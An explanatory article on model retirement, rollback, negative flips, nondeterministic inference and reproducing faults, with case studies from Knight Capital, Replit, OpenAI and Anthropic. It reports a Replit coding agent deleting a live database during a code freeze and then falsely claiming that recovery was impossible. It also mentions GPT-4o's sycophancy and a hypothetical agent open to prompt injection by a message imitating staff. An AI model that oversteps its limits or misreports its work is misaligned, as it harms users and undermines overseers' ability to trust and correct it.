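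Users' distress at losing a model is a real harm, but it is weak evidence that the model was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back flattering behavior in GPT-4o. The model may have been harming some of the users most attached to it, who would probably find an abrupt withdrawal hardest. An operator might reasonably withdraw such a model but still owe those users more help than an error message.

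### What breaks when a better model replaces an old one

A new model can also disrupt people who never cared which one they used. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 1,000 customer letters a day, and the old version sorts 800 of them correctly. The new version gets 850 right, but they are not the same 800 plus another 50. It gets 50 letters wrong that the old version had right, and 100 right that the old version had wrong:

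80% − 5% + 10% = 85%

The 5% is the negative flip rate. The company may notice those 50 letters more than the 100 improvements, because its staff already knew which kinds of letter the old version misread and checked those by hand, but nobody is checking the kinds the old version read well.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, described negative flips in image classification, and researchers later applied the idea to language models. Their methods for calculating the rate differ. *ELODI* (2022) divides the broken cases by all cases, which gives 5% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 50 out of 800, or 6.25%. The gap between the two rates is wider when the old model was less accurate.

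A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so comparing single runs will count some random variation as flips. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked three OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. To check how often this method raised false alarms, they shuffled the answers at random between the models 1,000 times and found almost none.

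| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
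| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On every test, both upgrades made the model reliably worse at answering some questions, even though the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score on all three. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because a question that every model always answers correctly cannot reveal a difference. The rates of decline would therefore probably be lower in everyday use.

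Some of the damage was to formatting. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might not have noticed any decline, but a program that expects an exact format might have stopped working.

The customer's prompts also affect how much breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a search result is relevant. In the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, 4.8% of judgments got worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A provider therefore cannot tell customers how much an upgrade will break, because that depends partly on the prompts those customers wrote.

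Moving customers to an older model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5, can break even more than an upgrade does. If the company with the letters had to go back to the old version, the 100 letters that the upgrade had fixed would be wrong again, and only the 50 it had broken would be right again. An operator that offers last year's model as a fallback should expect this, even if customers were content with that model last year.

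A customer could avoid many flips by sending only the risky cases to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that identify those cases, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two models' predictions. The best sign depended on the task, and none worked on every task. They tested fairly small models with downloadable weights because some of the signs require access to a model's internal calculations. Companies that sell models through an API do not usually provide that access. The method also requires the old model to be running, so it cannot be used after a forced retirement.

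### Deciding whether to stop

These losses can determine whether an operator should stop a system. In an invented example, engineers think there is a 20% chance that a suspected fault is real. A real fault would cost $100,000 an hour, so keeping the system running costs an expected $20,000 an hour. If customers have no fallback, stopping the system would cost them $40,000 an hour, and the operator should keep it running while investigating. If they have a fallback, stopping would cost them only $10,000 an hour, and the operator should stop it.

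The fallback lowers the probability of a real fault needed to justify stopping from 40% to 10%, which reverses the decision even though the evidence about the fault is the same.

The hourly figures leave out the cost of switching. Suppose customers have to spend $50,000 on testing and repairs whenever they move to the fallback, partly because of negative flips. Stopping the system for t hours then costs $50,000 + $10,000t, while leaving it running has an expected cost of $20,000t. These are equal at five hours, so the engineers should leave the system running if they expect to settle the question in two hours and stop it if they expect to need a day.

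The harm per hour from an outage or a fault can also change. Ethereum traders were still releasing fewer programs two days after an outage, so even a short stop can do harm after the service returns. In a longer stop, some customers will find substitutes and lose less each day, while others will run out of savings or patience. The harm from a fault can change much faster, particularly if an AI agent is copying credentials from one machine to another.

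Irreversible harm can outweigh all the other costs. Suppose that a real fault also has a 1% chance each hour of causing a disaster that would cost $20 million. This adds 0.2 × 0.01 × $20 million, or $40,000, to the expected hourly cost of keeping the system running, raising it to $60,000. The operator should now stop the system even if its customers have no fallback. If the disaster would kill people, a dollar estimate is a poor guide, and the operator has a further reason to stop early because deaths, unlike a mistaken shutdown, cannot be reversed.

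Stopping a system can also do irreversible harm. If a hospital relies on it to spot dangerous drug combinations and has no substitute, patients could die during an outage that other customers hardly notice. An average cost of $40,000 an hour across all customers would not reveal those deaths.

Who bears each cost also matters. A company that loses revenue during a stop, but does not pay for the harm its system does to outsiders, has an incentive to keep it running. In the invented case, if the operator bore only a tenth of the $100,000 an hour, its own expected cost of keeping the system running would be $2,000 an hour. The operator would then consider a stop too expensive even if every customer had a fallback.

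## Whether a rollback restores the earlier behaviour

A rollback can be the least disruptive correction, because the service keeps running on a version its users already know, but only if that version behaves as it did before. An operator can reload exactly the same weights and still get different behaviour, because the rest of the system has changed since they were last in use.

### What changes around the model

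If a company goes back to last month's model and changes nothing else, the system prompt may still contain instructions that engineers wrote to correct problems with the newer model. For example, if they added an instruction to be brief because the newer model's answers were too long, the older model, which never had that problem, may give answers too short to be useful.

Changes to tools cause problems that are harder to notice. For example, if engineers have changed the payment tool to take amounts in cents instead of dollars, the old model still sends 40 for a $40 payment, and the customer gets 40 cents. The tool reports no error because 40 is a valid amount.

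A rollback can also break document search without producing an error. Many systems turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A separate model computes the embeddings, and two such models generally give the same text unrelated numbers. If the operator restores the old embedding model but keeps an index built with the new one, the search returns more or less arbitrary documents, and the language model writes fluent answers based on them.

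Fraud detectors and similar systems depend on features, the measured quantities a model receives as input. If engineers have changed "time since last purchase" from days to hours, the old model will treat a purchase made 48 hours ago as one made 48 days ago.

Alenezi describes a system's configuration as a set of six parts, c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e): the code, a snapshot of the data, the feature definitions, the model's weights, the prompts and the environment. The system's behaviour depends on all six, so an operator should record which versions worked together and roll them back as a set, rather than rolling back the model alone. The paper is a synthesis and contains no new data, but counting the possible combinations is nearly enough to support its argument. If each part has changed once, there are 64 combinations of old and new, and the company may have used only two of them. Restoring only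 the weights would then produce a combination the company has never run.

For AI agents, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) also counts memory, tools, the logic that coordinates the agent's steps, and constraints such as permissions as parts of the configuration. Much of the memory comes from users, so restoring a month-old copy would erase whatever customers had told the agent since. The rule about restoring the whole configuration therefore needs an exception. Engineers can restore the parts they made themselves, but they usually have to convert the accumulated state into a form that the old version can use.

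Even a perfectly restored configuration may behave differently than it did before, because the requests it receives may have changed. Alenezi points out that a system can drift out of its acceptable range even when nobody has changed any part of it. For example, if a shop restores its old model the week after a new product goes on sale, customers will ask about a product the model has no information on.

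### A customer-service agent goes back a version

A hypothetical example shows how such mismatches do damage. Version 1 of a shop's customer-service agent answers questions and recommends refunds, which staff then pay. Its memory holds one line for each order, either "refund paid: yes" or "refund paid: no". Version 2 can pay refunds itself, and it replaces that line with a list of payments, each with a date and an amount.

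Version 2 runs for three days and pays 600 refunds averaging $40, or $24,000 in total. Engineers then discover that 200 of the customers were not entitled to a refund. They restore version 1 with its old weights, prompt and tools, and the wrong payments stop.

The 600 refunds remain paid after the rollback, but version 1 cannot find the records of them. It searches for the line it used to keep, finds nothing and treats the order as not refunded. If 90 of these customers write again about the same order, version 1 may recommend 90 second refunds, worth $3,600, and staff who rely on its recommendations will pay them. The rollback causes this mistake, since neither version would have made it with a memory in its own format.

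Restoring the memory from a copy made before the release does not help, because all 600 orders in that copy still carry the line "refund paid: no"; the payments came later. The shop would also lose three days of new addresses, complaints and promises to customers. The engineers have to convert version 2's lists into version 1's lines and check the result against the payment company's records, which are correct whichever version of the agent is running. They could have avoided this work by having version 2 write the old line as well as the new list until they were sure they would not roll back.

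### Copies, compensating actions and permanent effects

The shop can restore the weights, the prompt, the tool definitions and the search index from copies, but it has to offset the mistaken refunds with a new action, called a compensating action. If the bank has not yet processed a payment, the shop can cancel it. Otherwise it has to ask the customer for the money back, which annoys them. If 120 of the 200 customers return their $40, the shop recovers $4,800 and loses $3,200.

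Other effects are permanent. If version 2 sent one customer's address to another customer, the shop can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient has seen the address. Lonkar writes that rollback restores configuration "but cannot reverse irreversible external actions".

An action can become harder to reverse as time passes. An hour after issuing a refund, a shop may be able to cancel it. A week later it needs the customer's cooperation, and a year later it may not be able to find the customer. Companies can therefore make rollbacks more effective by delaying consequential actions. If the shop holds every refund above $100 for a few hours before paying it, engineers who notice a fault that afternoon can delete the queued refunds.

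Lonkar wants operators to identify irreversible actions before they enable a new version, and to control those actions more strictly. Testing on a small share of live traffic may suit an agent that only summarises documents. For an agent that changes records or starts processes outside the company, Lonkar suggests running it in shadow mode or requiring a person's approval. This is sensible because a staged release reduces the number of bad payments but does not make them easier to recover.

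Compensating actions can also go wrong, so it seems safer to have ordinary software carry them out using the payment records than to have either version of the agent do it.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because one of its servers was still running old software. Its trading system was not an AI system, but regulators documented the failure in unusual detail. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how an automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the markets.

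In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code in the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had switched that function on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

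On 1 August, orders carrying the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer worked as it had in 2003, when it counted the shares bought for each customer and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

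Removing the new code, a natural reaction to trouble on the day of a release, would spread the fault from one of Knight's servers to all eight. The previous software on the seven working servers also contained Power Peg, and incoming orders would still carry the flag. To roll back safely, engineers would also have to change the flag on those orders, which is Alenezi's point about the unit of rollback.

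Stopping the router did not reverse the trades either. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost the $460 million on these positions, so that was roughly the cost of compensating for 45 minutes of trading.

Knight had a chance to prevent all this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

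### The deleted database at Replit

Recovery can also go better than expected. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a company whose customers build software by instructing an AI, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

In posts from the time, reprinted by the news site LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the data had come back from a backup. Both could be true, since a user can manually start a restoration from a backup.

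The false assurance came from the agent, and SFist reports that Replit attributed it to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. A customer who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. After an incident like this, people should check the list of backups to find out what is recoverable, rather than ask the agent that did the damage.

Replit's rollback probably worked partly because it covered so much. According to a description quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, it includes edits by the user and the AI, database changes and the AI's conversation, and affects the whole development environment. This comes close to rolling back the whole configuration as a unit, but good work done after the restore point is presumably lost along with the bad.

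According to Fortune, Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it should keep an agent that is experimenting away from live data.

Replit could also help because it held a backup. Vanlightly, a software engineer, describes a case where Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. This kind of agent works on the user's own computer, where the user can restore files only if they have made a copy.

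### Experiments on rollback and recovery

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rollback works on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate module that engineers can upgrade. The researchers activated upgraded modules and then made conditions worse by adding noise to the sensors, changing how the objects were distributed, delaying the motors, or all three. Software checked for failures and could restore the previous module.

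The team made 12 rollback attempts under each of the four conditions and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which set the chance events in the simulation. Of the 240 attempts, about 191 (79.6%) succeeded, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points between seeds. The paper's figures hardly support its claim that the combined disturbances were the hardest condition. The success rate was 78.3% both under the combined disturbances and under sensor noise alone, and 81.7% in the best condition, a difference of two rollbacks in 60.

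A rollback counted as successful if it restored a safe, working state, which is a weaker requirement than restoring the earlier behaviour. Qin and colleagues report that the arm's task success recovered only partially. The disturbances presumably continued after the rollback, so the old module had to work under conditions it had not been chosen for.

The study's most useful idea is that an upgrade can make rollback fail. In one example, a new grasping module uses 40% more force and skips a check of the arm's alignment. It grasps more successfully and every movement stays within the safety limits, so it looks better in ordinary tests. But the rollback procedure depended on the alignment check. The researchers therefore test whether recovery would still work before activating any module. They estimate that the success rate of rollbacks would fall from 79.6% to 58.3% without this test, and to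 52.1% without monitoring after activation. These two estimates are less reliable than the main result because the researchers calculated them from the full system's logs, assuming one stage was missing.

The 79.6% figure is not a reliable estimate for a chatbot or a payment agent. Qin and colleagues planted the faults themselves, and they acknowledge that their simulator makes recovery too easy because it can restore the arm and its surroundings instantly. A real arm might be holding something fragile. A chatbot has no motors or noisy sensors, so parts of its rollback may be more dependable. But a rollback in an online service can still fail for the same reasons: corrupted state, parts that no longer match, a trigger that comes too late, and the loss of the conditions for a safe abort. An operator should therefore have a complete stop ready in case the rollback fails.

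*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the repairs still needed after a rollback. Its test, BackBench, has 50 tasks on virtual desktop computers. Each task starts just after an agent has done harm and allows 15 or 50 steps to repair it. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel of an imitation of Slack. A good recovery deletes the message, checks who has access to the file and posts it in the correct channel with an explanation.

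The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two arrangements that produced ten recovery plans and chose one. In one arrangement, GPT-4.1 chose using written criteria. In the other, a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans chose. People then judged pairs of complete recoveries. The researchers estimate from these judgments that people would prefer the recovery to one by Sonnet 4.5 alone 67% of the time when the trained model chose the plan, and 61% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

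These percentages measure which recovery people preferred, not how much damage it repaired. Judges had to choose one even when both were poor, so 67% is compatible with a great deal of remaining damage. People also disagreed about what a good recovery is. When two of them compared the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. Such plans suit a misplaced file, but after a break-in they could leave the intruder a way back in, like the signing key that OpenAI's agents left behind in July 2026.

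The tasks also start from a known harm, whereas Anthropic needed weeks to find its August 2025 faults. In the simulated Slack, no colleague has read the spreadsheet. Li and colleagues accept that some damage is irreversible, in which case recovery may only reduce the consequences. Their results suggest that agents can learn to choose better repairs, but include no estimate of how much harm those repairs would undo in a real service.

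### Old faults that return

An exact rollback also restores the old version's faults. Developers often put security fixes into the same release as new features. Suppose version 1 of the shop's agent would reveal another customer's order to anyone who pasted in a message resembling an instruction from staff, and version 2 fixed this. When the shop restores version 1 to stop the mistaken refunds, it also restores the vulnerability. The danger may now be greater than before, because attackers can learn about the vulnerability from version 2's release notes.

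Knight's Power Peg was an old fault of this kind, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was probably still somewhat sycophantic. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier instead of restoring it exactly.

A restored version can be more dangerous than it was before if it inherits its successor's permissions. Suppose version 1 never had access to the payment system, so nobody gave it safeguards against being tricked into making payments. If the engineers restore it but forget to withdraw the access they granted to version 2, they create a risk that neither version had before.

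Engineers can reduce these risks by keeping security fixes outside the parts they expect to roll back. If the shop's database lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's orders, the fix survives any change of model. A fix trained into the weights is much harder to transfer, because someone would have to retrain the old model. The operator can also refuse to restore anything older than a minimum version, though it may then have nothing safe to go back to.

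For this reason, restricting the new version is sometimes better than rolling it back. The shop could keep version 2 but withdraw its access to the payment system. This would stop the mistaken refunds immediately, keep the security fix and leave the memory in a format that the running version can read. Staff would have to pay refunds by hand, as they did with version 1, until the engineers repaired version 2.

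### What a rehearsed rollback must test

Lonkar recommends that operators treat rollback as a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. The rollback material may include the previous configuration, information about memory formats, tool and interface versions, feature flags, routing settings and steps for converting data. Lonkar has not tried this framework on a real agent, but several of these items correspond to failures at Knight or in the invented shop.

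Rehearsing a rollback on an empty test system proves very little, because the old version has no stored memory to misread. The engineers should copy the live system, replace the personal details, and let the new version serve simulated customers for a few days, with payments going to a dummy account. They then roll back and check whether the old version correctly interprets the memory entries the new version wrote, what happens to a refund that was half finished at the switch, and whether any of the new version's permissions remain. They also run the compensating payments twice to make sure that nobody is charged twice, and repeat every known attack that later versions had blocked.

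Operators need to confirm which version each server is running, a check that would have revealed the old code on Knight's eighth server. A rollback can take many hours, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o, and during that time both the old and new versions serve customers. Both will be writing to the same memory, so the rehearsal should send one customer's messages to the new version, then the old one, then the new one again.

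To find out whether the earlier behaviour has returned, engineers can run the old version on a fixed set of requests before the new release, score each answer from 0 to 1, and repeat this after the rehearsed rollback. Let d be the average change in score, n the number of requests and e the chance of error that they accept. If the requests are independent, a bound that Lonkar uses puts the true change no lower than

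d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n)

with probability 1 − e. If the scores have not changed on average and the engineers accept a 5% chance of error, they need about 2,400 requests to rule out a fall of more than 5 percentage points. Lonkar's full method also corrects for a scorer that favours one version, which takes more data. Rare but serious actions, such as large payments, need separate tests, because an average over 2,400 requests could easily hide them.

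A rehearsal's result also becomes outdated. A rollback that works three days after a release may fail after three months, when the new version has written far more memory and engineers have deleted the old fields or retired the old tools. The operator should know when a rollback will stop working, because after that its only options are to repair, restrict or stop the new version.

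## Whether past behaviour can be reproduced

A rehearsed rollback can show that an old version still behaves acceptably on average. Someone investigating a complaint may instead want to repeat one disputed answer exactly, or to find out how often the system would have given such answers to other people. Repeating the answer exactly is harder, even for the company that runs the model.

### What an exact rerun needs

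An exact rerun needs the model's weights, the full prompt, the decoding settings, the random seed, any documents the system retrieved, the results of any tools it used, the serving software and the hardware.

Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how the software uses the model's probabilities to pick each token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks partly at random, using a sequence of numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always generates the same sequence.

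An investigator needs the full prompt exactly as it reached the model, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and anything the memory added, as well as what the user typed. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind OpenAI's coding agent compared the raw tokens that several months' versions of its API software had sent to the model. The team found two extra newlines around the description of the tools and concluded that these did not affect performance, but even a difference that small could change the wording of an answer.

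A customer can save her own prompts, documents and tool results. Pinning a model snapshot keeps at most the weights unchanged, and the operator normally controls the serving software and hardware.

### Why the same request gets different answers

Even if the investigator has everything on the list and sets the temperature to zero, she usually will not get the same text every time, because of the way computers add.

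Computers keep only a limited number of digits for most of the numbers in a language model. A machine that kept three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and round the result from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the machine adds it to a much larger number, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Shuffling them 10,000 times and adding them up each time produced 102 different sums.

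Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results. The lab found that language models don't normally have the problem often blamed for varying answers, in which a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order and the chip therefore adds up their results in a different order each time.

The variation in answers comes from other people's requests. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is much more efficient. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and the software divides the sums among the cores differently for different batch sizes. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers, but no single user can arrange that.

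These rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect, because one token is much more likely than the others. Occasionally two tokens are almost equally likely, and rounding determines which one is chosen. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can change too.

Researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

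Both are true, so the variation harmed nobody, but it would worry an investigator. Two of these answers chosen at random would match less than 8% of the time. If "New York City" had been a dangerous mistake, a single rerun would have missed it 99.2% of the time, and the investigator would have needed about 370 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These estimates assume that the server was about as busy during the reruns as during the original test.

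### Repeatable serving and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the software divide every sum in the same way whatever the batch size. To add up 1,000 numbers, ordinary software might split them into four groups of 250 when four cores are free, and into fewer groups when the server is busy. The modified software always uses groups of 256, with the last 232 numbers in a smaller group. This can leave some cores idle when there are few requests, so the chip does less work. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

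In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 62% longer than the ordinary software, though the researchers had not put much effort into its speed.

Developers of open-source serving software soon adopted the method. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the SGLang program reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in its two best configurations. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in the ordinary mode and only one in the repeatable mode. SGLang also lets users attach a seed to each request, so answers can be repeatable even at a temperature above zero. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At that time it did not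 work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest open-weight models.

By November 2026, another open-source program, vLLM, supported several such models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the feature as still in beta and notes that it may slow the server down, but gives no figure. The feature also switches off some optimisations that could bring the variation back.

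If a repeatable answer takes a third longer to produce, an operator would need roughly a third more chips to serve the same traffic. Few operators would accept that for casual conversation. A bank that summarises loan applications might, because it handles far fewer requests and may have to defend each summary.

The operator also has to switch on repeatable serving before anything goes wrong. If an ordinary server produced the disputed answer, that answer depended partly on the other requests in its batch, which nobody recorded. Rerunning the request in repeatable mode gives one consistent answer, but it may not be the one the customer received. The operator may also need the original chips and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics chip or version of the underlying software may still give different values.

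### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Differences in numerical precision contributed to a real fault at Anthropic in August 2025, one of three that overlapped.

| Fault | Models affected | Start | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | New routing code from 4 September |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback completed on 2 September |
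| The likeliest token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 26 August | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3, later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

Anthropic used a rollback to correct every fault except the routing fault, which at its worst affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A wrongly configured server program on TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused some users who wrote in English to see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others to get code with obvious syntax errors. This fault was the easiest to recognise, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

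The bug that made tokens disappear was much harder to find. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

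On 26 August 2025 they released code that properly fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in the approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

The bug appeared under conditions unrelated to the user's request, so the same prompt might work on one attempt and fail on the next. It depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer could make it disappear by looking for it. Anthropic's engineers, with access to everything, never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and an outsider with the right weights and prompt would have had very little chance of doing so.

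Users' reports were confusing as well. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the routing fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky": later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore get poor responses repeatedly while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. A customer trying to confirm the complaints through Google would have needed at least about 750,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server.

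The privacy controls that hampered the engineers applied especially to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Letting staff read everyone's conversations would have sped up the investigation, but it would have reduced the privacy of millions of people who had not complained. Anthropic instead asked users to keep sending reports and promised better tools for examining them. OpenAI's Codex team did much the same a month later, improving the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported session through the company's systems to the exact hardware that had run it. This seems a sensible compromise because the people who complain can choose to hand over the evidence, although faults that users don't notice will still go unreported.

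Anthropic's public explanation also changed as the investigation continued. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes the first notice, which described a software update that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had resolved two faults and named Sonnet 4 as one of the models affected by the second. The final account, on 17 September, described three faults and said only that the token bug could have affected Sonnet 4. An auditor who had designed a test around either of the earlier notices would have missed at least one fault.

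Anthropic's repair changed the system again by replacing the approximate method with an exact one, at a small loss of efficiency. The company notes that this may slightly change which tokens count as likely enough to use, so a few users might want to adjust their settings. Sonnet 4 had the same weights in July and October 2025, but the software around them had changed, and customers could not reverse those changes.

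### Later investigations

OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints in October 2025. Its engineers tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, as well as two months of prompt changes, and found no decline in either. They then examined each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which they removed from service.

They also found a bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, which they estimated had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Changes in how people used Codex explained some of the complaints. More sessions were long enough that the software summarised the conversation and continued from the summary, and accuracy fell each time it did this. Tibo reports that the team found no single large cause. The conclusion is plausible, but outsiders cannot test the part about hardware, because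 the machines are no longer in use.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers again had trouble reproducing what users saw. Employees often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Even when they tested the public build, an unrelated change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. If the operator has kept the old code, an investigator may therefore be able to find a fault by reading it, even when she can't reproduce the fault.

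The engineers found the harmful line in the system prompt with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time and measures the effect. Outsiders have found it harder to establish what the prompt contained. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a Reddit user found the instructions about brevity still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the user quoted the phrase "short and concise", while the line Anthropic says it removed set limits of 25 and 100 words, so these may well be different instructions. A dated public copy of each system prompt would have settled the question quickly. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic to at least tell users when the prompt changes.

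Records of planned changes also do not always match what was running. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 25 July a faulty configuration disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API from about 1:59 to 2:50 am Pacific time, when engineers rolled it back. An automated process later reinstalled it because a bug had prevented the engineers from blocking it properly, and a second disruption lasted from 4:24 to 4:58. The failure made services unavailable and did not change the quality of answers, but anyone trying to reproduce an error from 4:30 using only the record of the first rollback would have tested the wrong configuration.

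### Showing that a fault is gone

Statistical reproduction can also test whether a correction worked. Suppose a fault appears in 2 of 1,000 runs. The company makes a correction, runs the system another 1,000 times and sees no fault. If the correction had done nothing, and the true rate was still 0.2%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be

0.998^1000 ≈ 13.5%

This is weak evidence of success. About 1,500 clean runs would bring the chance down to 5%.

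Even 1,500 runs may be too few, because the true rate may not have been 0.2%. Two faults in 1,000 runs are compatible with a rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%. If the true rate was close to 0.02%, 1,500 runs would all be clean about 70% of the time, even with the fault unchanged.

A fairer test compares the two sets of runs directly. There are 2,500 runs in total and two faults. If the correction had no effect, the faults could have fallen anywhere, and the chance that both would fall in the first 1,000 is

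(1,000 / 2,500) × (999 / 2,499) ≈ 16%

The company would need nearly 3,500 clean runs to bring this down to 5%.

The company could also strengthen the evidence by running the old version more times. If it had run the old version 10,000 times and seen 20 faults, then 1,500 clean runs of the new version would leave only about a 6% chance that all the faults fell on the old one by luck. But it can do this only if it still has a working copy of the old version.

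The number of clean runs needed also depends on how heavily the system is used. After n runs without the fault, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. For 1,500 runs that limit is 0.2%, which still allows up to 2,000 faults a day in a service with a million daily requests. To rule out more than 100 a day with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs.

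The calculations only hold if each run is an independent chance for the fault to appear. With sticky routing, 1,500 messages in 15 conversations may be little more than 15 independent tests, because all the messages in a conversation tend to reach the same server. The test must also include the conditions that trigger the fault. The deletion bug in Claude Code needed an idle hour, so engineers could have run a million new sessions without seeing it and, using the formula, concluded with almost complete confidence that it did not exist.

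### Detecting a change from outside

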